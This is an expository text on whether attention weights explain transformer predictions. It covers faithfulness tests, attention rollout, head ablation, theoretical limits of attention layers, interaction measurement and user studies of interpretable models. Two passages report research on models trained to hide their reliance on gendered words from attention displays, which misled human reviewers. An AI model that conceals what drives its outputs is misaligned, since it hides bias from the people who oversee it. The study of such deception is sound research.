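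They take the poor scores in the last column as evidence against the substitute weights, which are mostly useless as guides to important words. On film reviews, however, the second network scored 0.905 with weights that gave the simple network only 0.700. It must have found the relevant information despite its attention, presumably because the recurrent encoder had already spread that information across the text. This strengthens the case against assuming that weights are faithful, because a BiLSTM can predict well with weights that point to the wrong words, and nobody could tell this from its accuracy.

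Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, and each might depend heavily on its own attention weights, so finding a second network with different weights doesn't show that the original's are misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. That seems a fair reading of both sets of results. Attention weights can also be made misleading on purpose. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models that relied on words such as "he" and "she" to predict people's occupations while giving those words almost no attention.

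### Why transformers are harder to read

All but the last of these results mainly concern recurrent networks with attention near the output, and Serrano and Smith warn that other kinds of attention may behave differently. Current language models are transformers, which have many attention layers. In each layer, every position uses its own query to compute a weighted average of the other positions. The network adds this average to the vector already at the position, through a *residual connection*. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, and the next attention layer takes the results as input.

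The first premise fails because information also travels through the residual connections without any attention weight. The third premise holds at most in the first layer. After that, the vector at "again" includes information from "paid" and "late", so a weight on "again" in the tenth layer is a weight on that mixture.

There are also too many weights to read. The smaller version of BERT, a widely used transformer from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 100 words, each of the 144 heads computes 100 × 100 weights, which makes 1.44 million in total. Anyone who displays one head, or an average of several, is choosing what to leave out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that many displays for images use only the last layer's weights, which give only a partial view of how information flows.

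*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace attention weights back to the original words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the calculation as the product of (A + I)/2 over all layers. A is a layer's matrix of attention weights, usually averaged over the heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own content through the residual connection.

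Suppose a two-layer transformer reads "not bad" and makes its prediction from the vector at "bad". In the first layer, "bad" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while "not" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "bad" gives 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself. Someone who looked only at the last layer would conclude that "not" hardly mattered.

1. In the first layer, half of what is at "bad" is its old content and half comes from attention. The share from "not" is therefore 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the share from "bad" is 0.6.
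2. In the second layer, the same calculation gives a share of 0.05 from the position of "not" and 0.95 from the position of "bad".
3. The position of "bad" already contains 40% "not". The total share of "not" is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43.

Rollout corrects an obvious mistake here, but it relies on the strong assumptions that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally, that all heads matter equally, and that a weight measures how much content moves, regardless of the size of the value vector. It also ignores the feed-forward layers and gives the same map for every class. Because all its numbers are positive, it can't show that a word counts against a prediction. Abnar and Zuidema nevertheless found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with gradients and with the effects of removing words.

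Newer methods relax some of these assumptions. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, gradient attention rollout adds gradients to the weights so that the map depends on the class. Relevance propagation distributes the score for one class backwards through the attention and feed-forward layers, keeping the total constant at each layer. These methods can be more informative than the raw weights, but they are post-hoc explanations, so they need the same faithfulness tests as LIME or a saliency map.

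*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a study of foot ulcers, shows how easily tests of plausibility and faithfulness can be confused. It compared rollout with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency map, for a network that outlines wounds in photographs. A map that covers the wound is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network relied on the wound. Grad-CAM concentrated more on the wounds by two measures. Rollout did slightly better on a stricter measure of overlap, though both did badly (0.053 for rollout and 0.011 for Grad-CAM, where 1 is a perfect match). The study describes Grad-CAM's maps as sharper but rollout as more faithful to the network's internal calculation.

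### Removing and changing heads

Researchers can test an attention head by changing its output and checking whether the prediction changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads one at a time from a translation transformer. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those, the translations improved. A striking pattern of weights in a head therefore does not show that the model's predictions depend on that head.

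A head may matter even if removing it has little effect, because other heads may take over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an example in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the small language model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They identified 26 of its 144 heads that together account for most of this behaviour. Some of the 26 attend to "Mary" and raise its score. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had been doing little began to do the same job.

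In this model, attention weights were a useful clue to what a head does. The more weight the name-copying heads gave to a name, the more they raised its score. But a few other heads attended strongly to "Mary" and lowered its score. The two kinds of head look the same in a display of attention weights, and Wang and colleagues could tell them apart only by examining what each head added to the output.

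The case for attention weights as explanations is stronger for heads that retrieve information from long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to a word in the document when the model copies that word into its answer. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. Disabling them made models fail to find facts in the document and invent answers, whereas disabling the same number of random heads did little harm. When one of these heads attends to a sentence during copying, that sentence is probably the source of the answer.

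Even then, the weights don't show why the head attended to that sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, follows information through a language model while holding the attention weights fixed, much as RETAIN does when it calculates contributions. Ameisen and colleagues list the method's failure to explain how the weights arise as a major limitation. In some tasks, the main step is choosing where to attend.

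### Attention as evidence for other methods

Some recent work builds explanations from attention weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that they are a natural starting point because they are part of the model's own calculation. It combines them with *Shapley values*, which divide a total among several words by averaging what each word adds to every possible group of the others. The attention weights determine how much each group is worth. The division is fair by the rules of the Shapley method, but it can only be as faithful to the model as the attention weights are.

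Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much weight to give each attention head. They remove parts of many texts, measure how the language model's output changes, and fit a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts those changes. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights and these coefficients. It performed as well as methods that rerun the model many times for each text, with much less computation, whereas a plain average over the heads was unreliable.

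This is probably the best recent result in favour of attention. It shows that a large transformer's attention weights contain enough information to identify influential parts of a text, at least once experiments have established which heads to use. A reader who sees only the shaded words doesn't have the coefficients from those experiments. The coefficients also describe one model's behaviour on texts like those tested, so a developer who retrains the model or applies it to very different documents would have to check them again.

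## Feature interactions in attention networks

An attention weight links the position that computes an average to one of the positions it draws on. It is partly true that a single attention layer can combine features only in pairs, but the weights do not show which features interact.

### Detecting pairs and triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied what attention can compute, using a puzzle about lists of whole numbers. In the pair version, the network must mark every number that gives a multiple of a fixed number M when added to some number in the list. In the triple version, it must mark every number that gives a multiple of M when added to two others.

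A single attention head can solve the pair version with keys of only three entries.

1. The network treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock with M hours. The queries and keys contain the sines and cosines of these angles, arranged so that the score between two numbers x and y is c × cos(2π(x + y)/M). This reaches its maximum, c, only when x + y is a multiple of M.
2. The network adds a blank position, whose score is always c. The blank has a value of 0 and every number has a value of 1.
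3. A number without a partner gives nearly all its weight to the blank, so its average is close to 0. A number with one partner divides its weight between the partner and the blank, so its average is about 0.5.
4. The feed-forward layer marks the number if its average is above, say, 0.25.

The table shows the weights for the list 3, 7, 4 with M = 10 and c = 20.

| Number | Weight on 3 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 4 | Weight on blank | Average | Marked? |
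|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | No |

Here the weights do reveal the interaction, because 3 and 7 attend to each other. But a reader needs to know how the network works to see this, since the blank gets as much weight as the partner.

The triple version is much harder for one layer. Suppose the layer has H heads, each head's vectors have m entries, and the network stores each entry with p bits. The layer can then deliver roughly Hmp bits to one position. Sanford and colleagues prove that, to solve the triple version for every list of N numbers, one layer needs Hmp to be at least a constant times N/log log N. Because log log N is less than 3 even for a million numbers (using natural logarithms), Hmp has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

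The proof uses the layer to solve a communication problem between two people. Alice and Bob each have a private row of n yes-or-no answers, and they want to know whether both have a "yes" in the same position anywhere in their rows. A classic theorem shows that any fixed procedure that always gets this right needs at least n bits of communication in the worst case. Alice and Bob could use the attention layer as follows.

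1. They build a list that starts with 0. For her first, second and third answers, Alice adds 2, 3 and 4 if the answer is "yes", and 1 if it is "no". Bob does the same with M − 2, M − 3 and M − 4.
2. Suppose M = 10, Alice has yes, no, yes, and Bob has no, yes, yes. The list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6. The opening 0 belongs to a triple (0 + 4 + 6 = 10) because both have "yes" in third place. If they had no "yes" in common, it would not belong to any triple.
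3. To find out whether the layer marks the 0, they need each head's weighted average at that position. This average is one sum divided by another, and both sums split into a part from Alice's numbers and a part from Bob's. Alice therefore only has to send her share of the sums, however long her row is.
4. Together they exchange about Hmp bits, multiplied by a factor of log log N for rounding. If that were less than n, they would have broken the theorem, so no layer that small can solve the puzzle.

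The third step also explains why pairs are easier. Each term in the two sums depends on the position that computes the average and one other position, much like a term in an additive model with pair functions. For the 0 in this list, no term contains both Alice's 4 and Bob's 6.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a small layer might still be right about most lists. It also leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't give a length at which any particular network would fail. Storing numbers with more digits increases p but doesn't avoid the limit. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) use a different method of proof in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* to show that even with unlimited precision, a single layer needs many heads, long vectors or a large feed-forward part.

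The puzzle becomes easy with a little extra structure. If two of the three numbers are always neighbours, two small layers are enough, because the first can add up neighbours and the second can find pairs. If all three numbers are close together, one layer is enough, because it can collect the whole neighbourhood and its feed-forward layer can check it. A second layer also solves the special lists used in the proof. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language rarely requires anything harder, since a subject, verb and object are usually near each other and a model can link two of them before adding the third.

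They only conjecture that a small transformer with several layers must fail on unrestricted lists. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, describe this as an established result, but Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, still call it a conjecture.

### Combining facts in several steps

Questions that combine two facts also involve three parts of a text. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, give the example of a prompt that contains "Alan Turing was born in London" and "London is in the UK", among many similar facts, and asks which country Turing was born in. At the position of "Turing" in the question, one attention layer can find the first fact by matching the name. But the layer computes all its weights at once, so it can't use "London" from the first fact to look up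 the second.

Peng and colleagues call this *function composition*, because the answer comes from applying one function (person to city) and then another (city to country). They prove that if each function has n entries, one layer can't always answer correctly when H(m + 1)p is less than n log₂ n. The argument is again about communication. Whoever holds the list of cities doesn't know which city matters, so they must send enough bits to describe the whole list.

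This theorem has no hidden constant, so we can calculate when it starts to apply. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 heads per layer with 128 entries each. With 16 bits per entry, H(m + 1)p is about 198,000, which is less than n log₂ n only if n is above roughly 14,000. GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, too few for the theorem to apply. Some later models accept long enough prompts, but they also have many layers, and a second layer is enough to compose two functions.

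In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit on transformers with several layers. The task is to compute a chain of L functions, each of which combines the previous result with another input from the prompt. A transformer with L layers must be large to do this, but one with L + 1 layers can be very small. The proof covers models in which each position attends only to earlier positions, as in most current language models. Proving something similar for transformers in which every position attends to the whole text would mean a breakthrough on long-standing problems about the power of circuits.

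The bound is extremely weak for real networks. It rules out L layers only when Hmp is at most n^(1/2⁴ᴸ), where n is the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even with a prompt of a million tokens, the bound rules out only networks with Hmp below about 1.06. The theorem is important because it shows that extra depth can in principle replace an enormous amount of width, but it can't explain a mistake by any existing model. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) adds that the proof depends on the extra input at each step, and that no one seemed to have proved such a bound for a plain chain of facts.

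Step-by-step generation extends what a network with few layers can compute. If the model first writes "Turing was born in London", "London" becomes part of its input, and the next calculation can use it to look up the country. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can compute their chain this way, with one written step for each function. But Peng and colleagues prove that for sufficiently long chains, the number of written steps one layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/Hmp), where n is again the number of entries in the function.

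Writing out steps also changes what the attention weights show. When the model produces "UK", it may attend to the "London" it has just written and to the fact about London, with almost no weight on the fact about Turing, even though the answer depends on it. To see that connection, a reader would also have to look at the weights from the earlier step, where the model wrote "London".

### Attention to three positions at once

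*Third-order attention* can relate three positions at once because it gives a weight to every pair of other positions. It computes each score by multiplying the matching entries of a query and two keys and adding up the products. The softmax then covers all pairs of positions, and the output is a weighted average of products of two values. Sanford and colleagues show that one such head solves the triple puzzle with vectors of only five entries.

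The main obstacle to third-order attention is the amount of computation it needs. For a text of 10,000 tokens, ordinary attention computes 100 million scores per head and third-order attention computes a trillion. Roy and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole text, so they let each position combine 512 keys of one kind with 32 of the other, all from a window of the text. This takes about as much computation as ordinary attention over 48,000 tokens. They report that models with this kind of attention did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning than ordinary transformers of similar size trained on the same amount of text. But because of the window, such a head can't compare three arbitrary positions in a long document.

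Other designs are meant to keep most of the power with less computation. Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose *Strassen attention*, which scores three positions by adding the scores of the three pairs among them. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) introduces *tree attention*, which in its simplest form scores only two of those pairs, the first position with the second and the second with the third. These pairs match the steps in the Turing example, where the question leads to London and London leads to the UK. The table gives that paper's comparison for a single layer with few heads.

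| Kind of attention | Time to compute exactly for n positions | Can compose two functions | Can compose three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | n² | No | No |
| Third-order | n³ | Yes | No |
| Strassen | n^2.37 | Yes | No |
| Tree | n² | Yes | Yes |

The figure for Strassen attention relies on a matrix multiplication method too complicated for practical use, so real programs would take longer. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) tries to reduce computation in another way, by replacing one of the two sets of positions with a running summary.

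Third-order heads do not make attention easier to interpret. For a text of 100 words, each one computes a million weights, a hundred times as many as an ordinary head. A large weight on a triple of positions would show that the head combined them, but later layers would still determine how the combination affected the output.

### How equal weights can hide an interaction

A small network shows how little we may learn from the weights. Suppose it takes four yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and must compute whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. This is the parity problem, and a decision tree needs 16 leaves to solve it for four features.

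1. The network gives all four answers the same attention score, so each has a weight of 0.25 whatever the answers are.
2. The value at each position is the answer itself. The weighted average is therefore the share of "yes" answers: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
3. The feed-forward layer converts this share, s, into the output with a zigzag function:

output = 4s − 8·max(0, s − 0.25) + 8·max(0, s − 0.5) − 8·max(0, s − 0.75).

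For one "yes", s is 0.25 and the output is 1. For two, s is 0.5 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Three give 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and four give 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0, so the network is always right. The construction needs nothing unusual, since functions of the form max(0, ...) are standard parts of feed-forward layers. The same design works for k answers, with weights of 1/k and more turns in the zigzag.

A different feed-forward layer would make the same attention weights serve a completely different purpose.

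| Number of "yes" answers | Weight on each answer | Network A: share of "yes" | Network B: at least one "yes"? | Network C: odd number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Network A has no interactions, because each "yes" adds 0.25 regardless of the other answers. In network B, a "yes" matters only if all the other answers are "no". In network C, every answer reverses the effect of every other. All three networks produce the same attention weights for every possible input, so a person who saw only the weights could not tell the networks apart.

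An attention weight can be large even when the features don't interact. Suppose that, at the position of an applicant's debt, a network always gives a weight of 0.9 to income and 0.1 to debt, and that the values are the two amounts. The result is 0.9 × income + 0.1 × debt, so the two features don't interact unless a later layer combines them.

Attention can also create an interaction by itself, when one word affects the weight on another. In the note "not bad", the word "not" could change how much weight "bad" gets. But a display of the weights for one text shows only the final weight on "bad". It doesn't show what that weight would have been without "not". Attention weights therefore show how a network mixes information from different positions, but not how those positions jointly affect the output.

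The order of an interaction is a poor guide to how hard it is for attention to compute. One layer can compute parity, which involves every input, because parity depends only on how many answers are "yes", and an average preserves that number. The same layer can't find triples, since the solution depends on exactly which numbers are in the list and a few averages can't preserve all of that information.

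Chakrabarti and colleagues list parity among the tasks that simple attention networks provably can't solve, which appears to contradict the example. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain that the proof, from a 2020 paper by Hahn, concerns *hardmax* attention, which picks the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging. The network here averages, and its zigzag is built for a known number of answers. With thousands of answers, one change would move the average so little that the feed-forward layer would need many turns and high precision. Peng and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can compute parity reliably at all practical lengths, but this doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

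### Measuring interactions directly

One can measure an interaction by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs. For two words, this takes four runs of the model: with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. Suppose a transformer gives a film review a score of +1 with "not bad", −2 with only "bad", −0.5 with only "not", and 0 with neither. The scores for the separate words add up to −2.5, but the two words together score +1, so the interaction is +3.5.

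Interactions among larger groups are harder to find. Suppose the parity network receives four "yes" answers, and answers are removed by setting them to 0. The interaction between any pair is −2 if the other two answers are both present or both removed, and +2 if only one of them is present. The average over all four cases is zero, so a method that reported average pair interactions would detect none. Finding the four-way interaction requires testing all 16 combinations of present and removed answers, and a text of 20 words has more than a million such combinations.

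*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) uses second derivatives, rather than deleting words, to measure how the influence of one word changes as another varies. The paper compares two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly judged it positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network judged it negative and appeared to treat both words as negative. The method thus showed why one model succeeded where the other failed, but it measures only interactions between pairs of words.

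*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to larger groups of features and much longer texts. Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle about 20 features, such as words or sentences, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter. It masks many combinations of features and describes the model's output as a sum of parity patterns, each depending on whether an odd or even number of features in some group remains. SPEX uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which combinations to mask, so it can find the few important patterns without trying every group. On long inputs, it reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score.

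SPEX can require tens of thousands of runs of the model for one text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a large group of features interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX therefore trains boosted trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This shortcut would probably miss the four-way parity in the small network, because no smaller group of answers interacts on average. SPEX could represent that interaction as a single pattern. The success of ProxySPEX on real tasks suggests that language models seldom depend heavily on such interactions.

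All three methods are post-hoc. They treat the finished transformer much as LIME treats a bank's network, and they need many extra calculations for each text. Their results also depend on what replaces a masked word, since a text with half its sentences missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. An interaction measured this way shows how the output changes but doesn't identify which part of the network is responsible. Butler and colleagues partly addressed this by masking attention heads instead of words, and found interactions between heads within and across layers.

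## What people can do with an interpretable model

A loan officer with a readable model might be able to predict what it will decide about an applicant, find its errors, judge when to follow it, and correct it. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, though people often treat all four as a single ability called "understanding". For example, an officer can correctly predict a rule list's output every time and never notice that one of the rules is bad.

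### Predicting the output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from the online job site Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The two-feature formula was

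price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives $1,015,000.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The table converts the reported test statistics into approximate differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The last column covers an unusual apartment that the model overpriced.

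| Experiment | Participants | Guessing the output: visible two-feature model against the other three | Staying close to the model: visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature | Correcting the overpriced apartment: visible against hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | No significant difference | 0.2 worse |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 1.0 better | No significant difference | 0.3 worse |
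| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 999 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.4 worse |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | Not tested | Not tested | No significant difference |

Showing people the formula helped them predict the model's output only when the formula was short. The two-feature model with a visible formula was much easier to predict than the others, but people who saw the eight-feature formula made worse guesses than any other group, including those who saw no formula.

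Rules can be hard to follow for reasons other than length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rule sets about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked one the system had made, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A bank, for example, might define "bad record" as "three late payments or a recent default" and use the term in several rules.

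New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both settings and on all three tasks. A bank that shortens its rules by inventing terms may therefore make the rules harder to use. Familiarity probably matters, though. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work faster.

In an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. This fits the earlier point that a rule in a list depends on all the rules before it. In a study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues, people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how the system worked, so shorter explanations aren't always better.

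### Deciding when to follow the model

On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them. Yet those who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output. In the first experiment, participants who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

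In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance. Again the formula made no significant difference, and neither did describing the hidden model as a human expert. The researchers chose the size of the first experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000 in how far people departed from the model, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

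Following a model more closely helps only when the model is right. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Finding errors

The overpriced apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula valued it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but the estimate is almost certainly too high. The formula valued a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000.

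In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who didn't, even though they could see the $350,000 per bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. Guessing the output first may also have fixed a high price in their minds, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess. A warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. That is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove it, since a warning would help anyone who had overlooked the layout for any reason.

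The researchers themselves used the formula's large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Someone who studies a formula for faults in advance may find errors that a person using it case by case will miss.

Professionals can miss errors too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, along with data with deliberate faults. Six used an additive model from InterpretML, and five used boosted trees with SHAP, a post-hoc method that uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features.

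To create one of the faults, the researchers had replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing entries. This made predicted income jump at 38, but only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about it. One user of the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve correctly showed that the model predicted higher incomes at 38, but the participant mistook an error in the data for a real pattern in incomes. Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

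A survey of 197 data scientists compared the two tools more systematically. Participants who used the additive model read the displays more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP. The researchers showed some participants displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. Even so, few people in any group explicitly said they were suspicious, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

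This is some of the most direct evidence that an additive model is easier to read than a post-hoc explanation. However, it compares only two software packages, and some of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML. The team did register its main comparisons before analysing the results.

Attention displays can mislead people about what a model relies on. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to hide their use of gendered words. In a small study, they showed people short biographies shaded by attention weight and asked whether gender had influenced the predicted occupation. The manipulated shading led people to think it had not. A developer can therefore hide a bias from people who trust the shading. The study doesn't show how often ordinary attention weights mislead people, or whether those weights help anyone find errors.

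### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia case that Lipton recounts is the best-known example of people finding and correcting an error in a readable model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case in full. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

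The project also tried a program that learned rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so they had usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

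The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

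Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one function for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised these two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern. An odd curve for heart rate also led them to discover that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

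An expert can correct the additive model by setting the asthma function to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each function averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average risk score unchanged. But setting the function to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although doctors believe it is dangerous. An asthmatic who also has chronic lung disease would still get a lower score because of the lung disease. Redrawing the function requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk without intensive treatment, which the records can't supply because they show how asthmatics fared with it. Caruana and colleagues report no test of a corrected model.

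The case is strong evidence that people can find a dangerous error in a readable model when accuracy on past records gives no sign of it, but weaker evidence that they usually will. The AAAS account says that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, which is true because the rule is so surprising. But the researchers needed doctors to explain it, and a less surprising error could easily escape notice. Suppose intensive treatment had removed most, but not all, of the extra risk from asthma. The model would then have shown a small increase in risk. Since everyone expected an increase, probably no one would have objected, even though the model would still have badly underestimated the danger of sending asthmatics home.

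Whether the pattern is an error depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers, presumably because they want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The model needs correcting only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

Experiments on correcting models are rarer than experiments on reading them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people who understand a system are better at debugging it. In their 2015 experiment, people trained a simple program to sort messages by topic. Those who could see which words had led to each prediction, and adjust the importance of those words, corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as those with an ordinary version. Because they had both an explanation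 and extra controls, it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Features that readers don't understand

The asthma rule alarmed people because they knew what asthma was. If the rule had assigned a lower risk to patients with "feature 17", they could have applied it just as easily, but they would have had no reason to question it. Unfamiliar features therefore do little to stop people from predicting a model's output, but they largely prevent people from finding and correcting its errors. In the alien experiments, for example, participants could follow the rules but could not have known whether a rule was wrong about aliens.

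Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried to measure how well people understand features and to build models using the results. They asked volunteers to rate the features of two data sets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about physical signs of smoking. After removing incomplete and very fast responses, they had 54 participants and about 14 ratings per feature. They selected the ten features most useful for prediction and trained a model on the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most useful features, regardless of the ratings.

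| Data set and model | Accuracy with the most useful features | Accuracy with clearer features | Average difficulty rating (1 is easiest, 5 is hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 → 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 → 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 → 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

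Using clearer features lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that designers can often avoid obscure ones without losing much accuracy. But the ratings also improved only modestly, and the smoking models still used "LDL", a measure of cholesterol that many readers wouldn't recognise.

The ratings also show that people may not understand a feature even when its name is familiar. In the smoking data, they found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature to understand, probably because they didn't know what the recorded values meant. A bank could have the same problem with a feature such as "account status: 3", and it may be better to document the feature than to remove it. Rossberg and colleagues asked people how well they thought they understood each feature, not whether they could use it to find an error. The researchers haven't yet tested the resulting explanations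 on readers.

### Missing comparisons

The apartment experiments tested one kind of model on people who earned $1 to $2.50 for taking part and had little practice with it. A loan officer who uses the same five rules every day for a year would know them by heart and might notice an unusual applicant more easily. Experience could also make the officer more likely to miss such an applicant, if the officer stops checking a model that is usually right.

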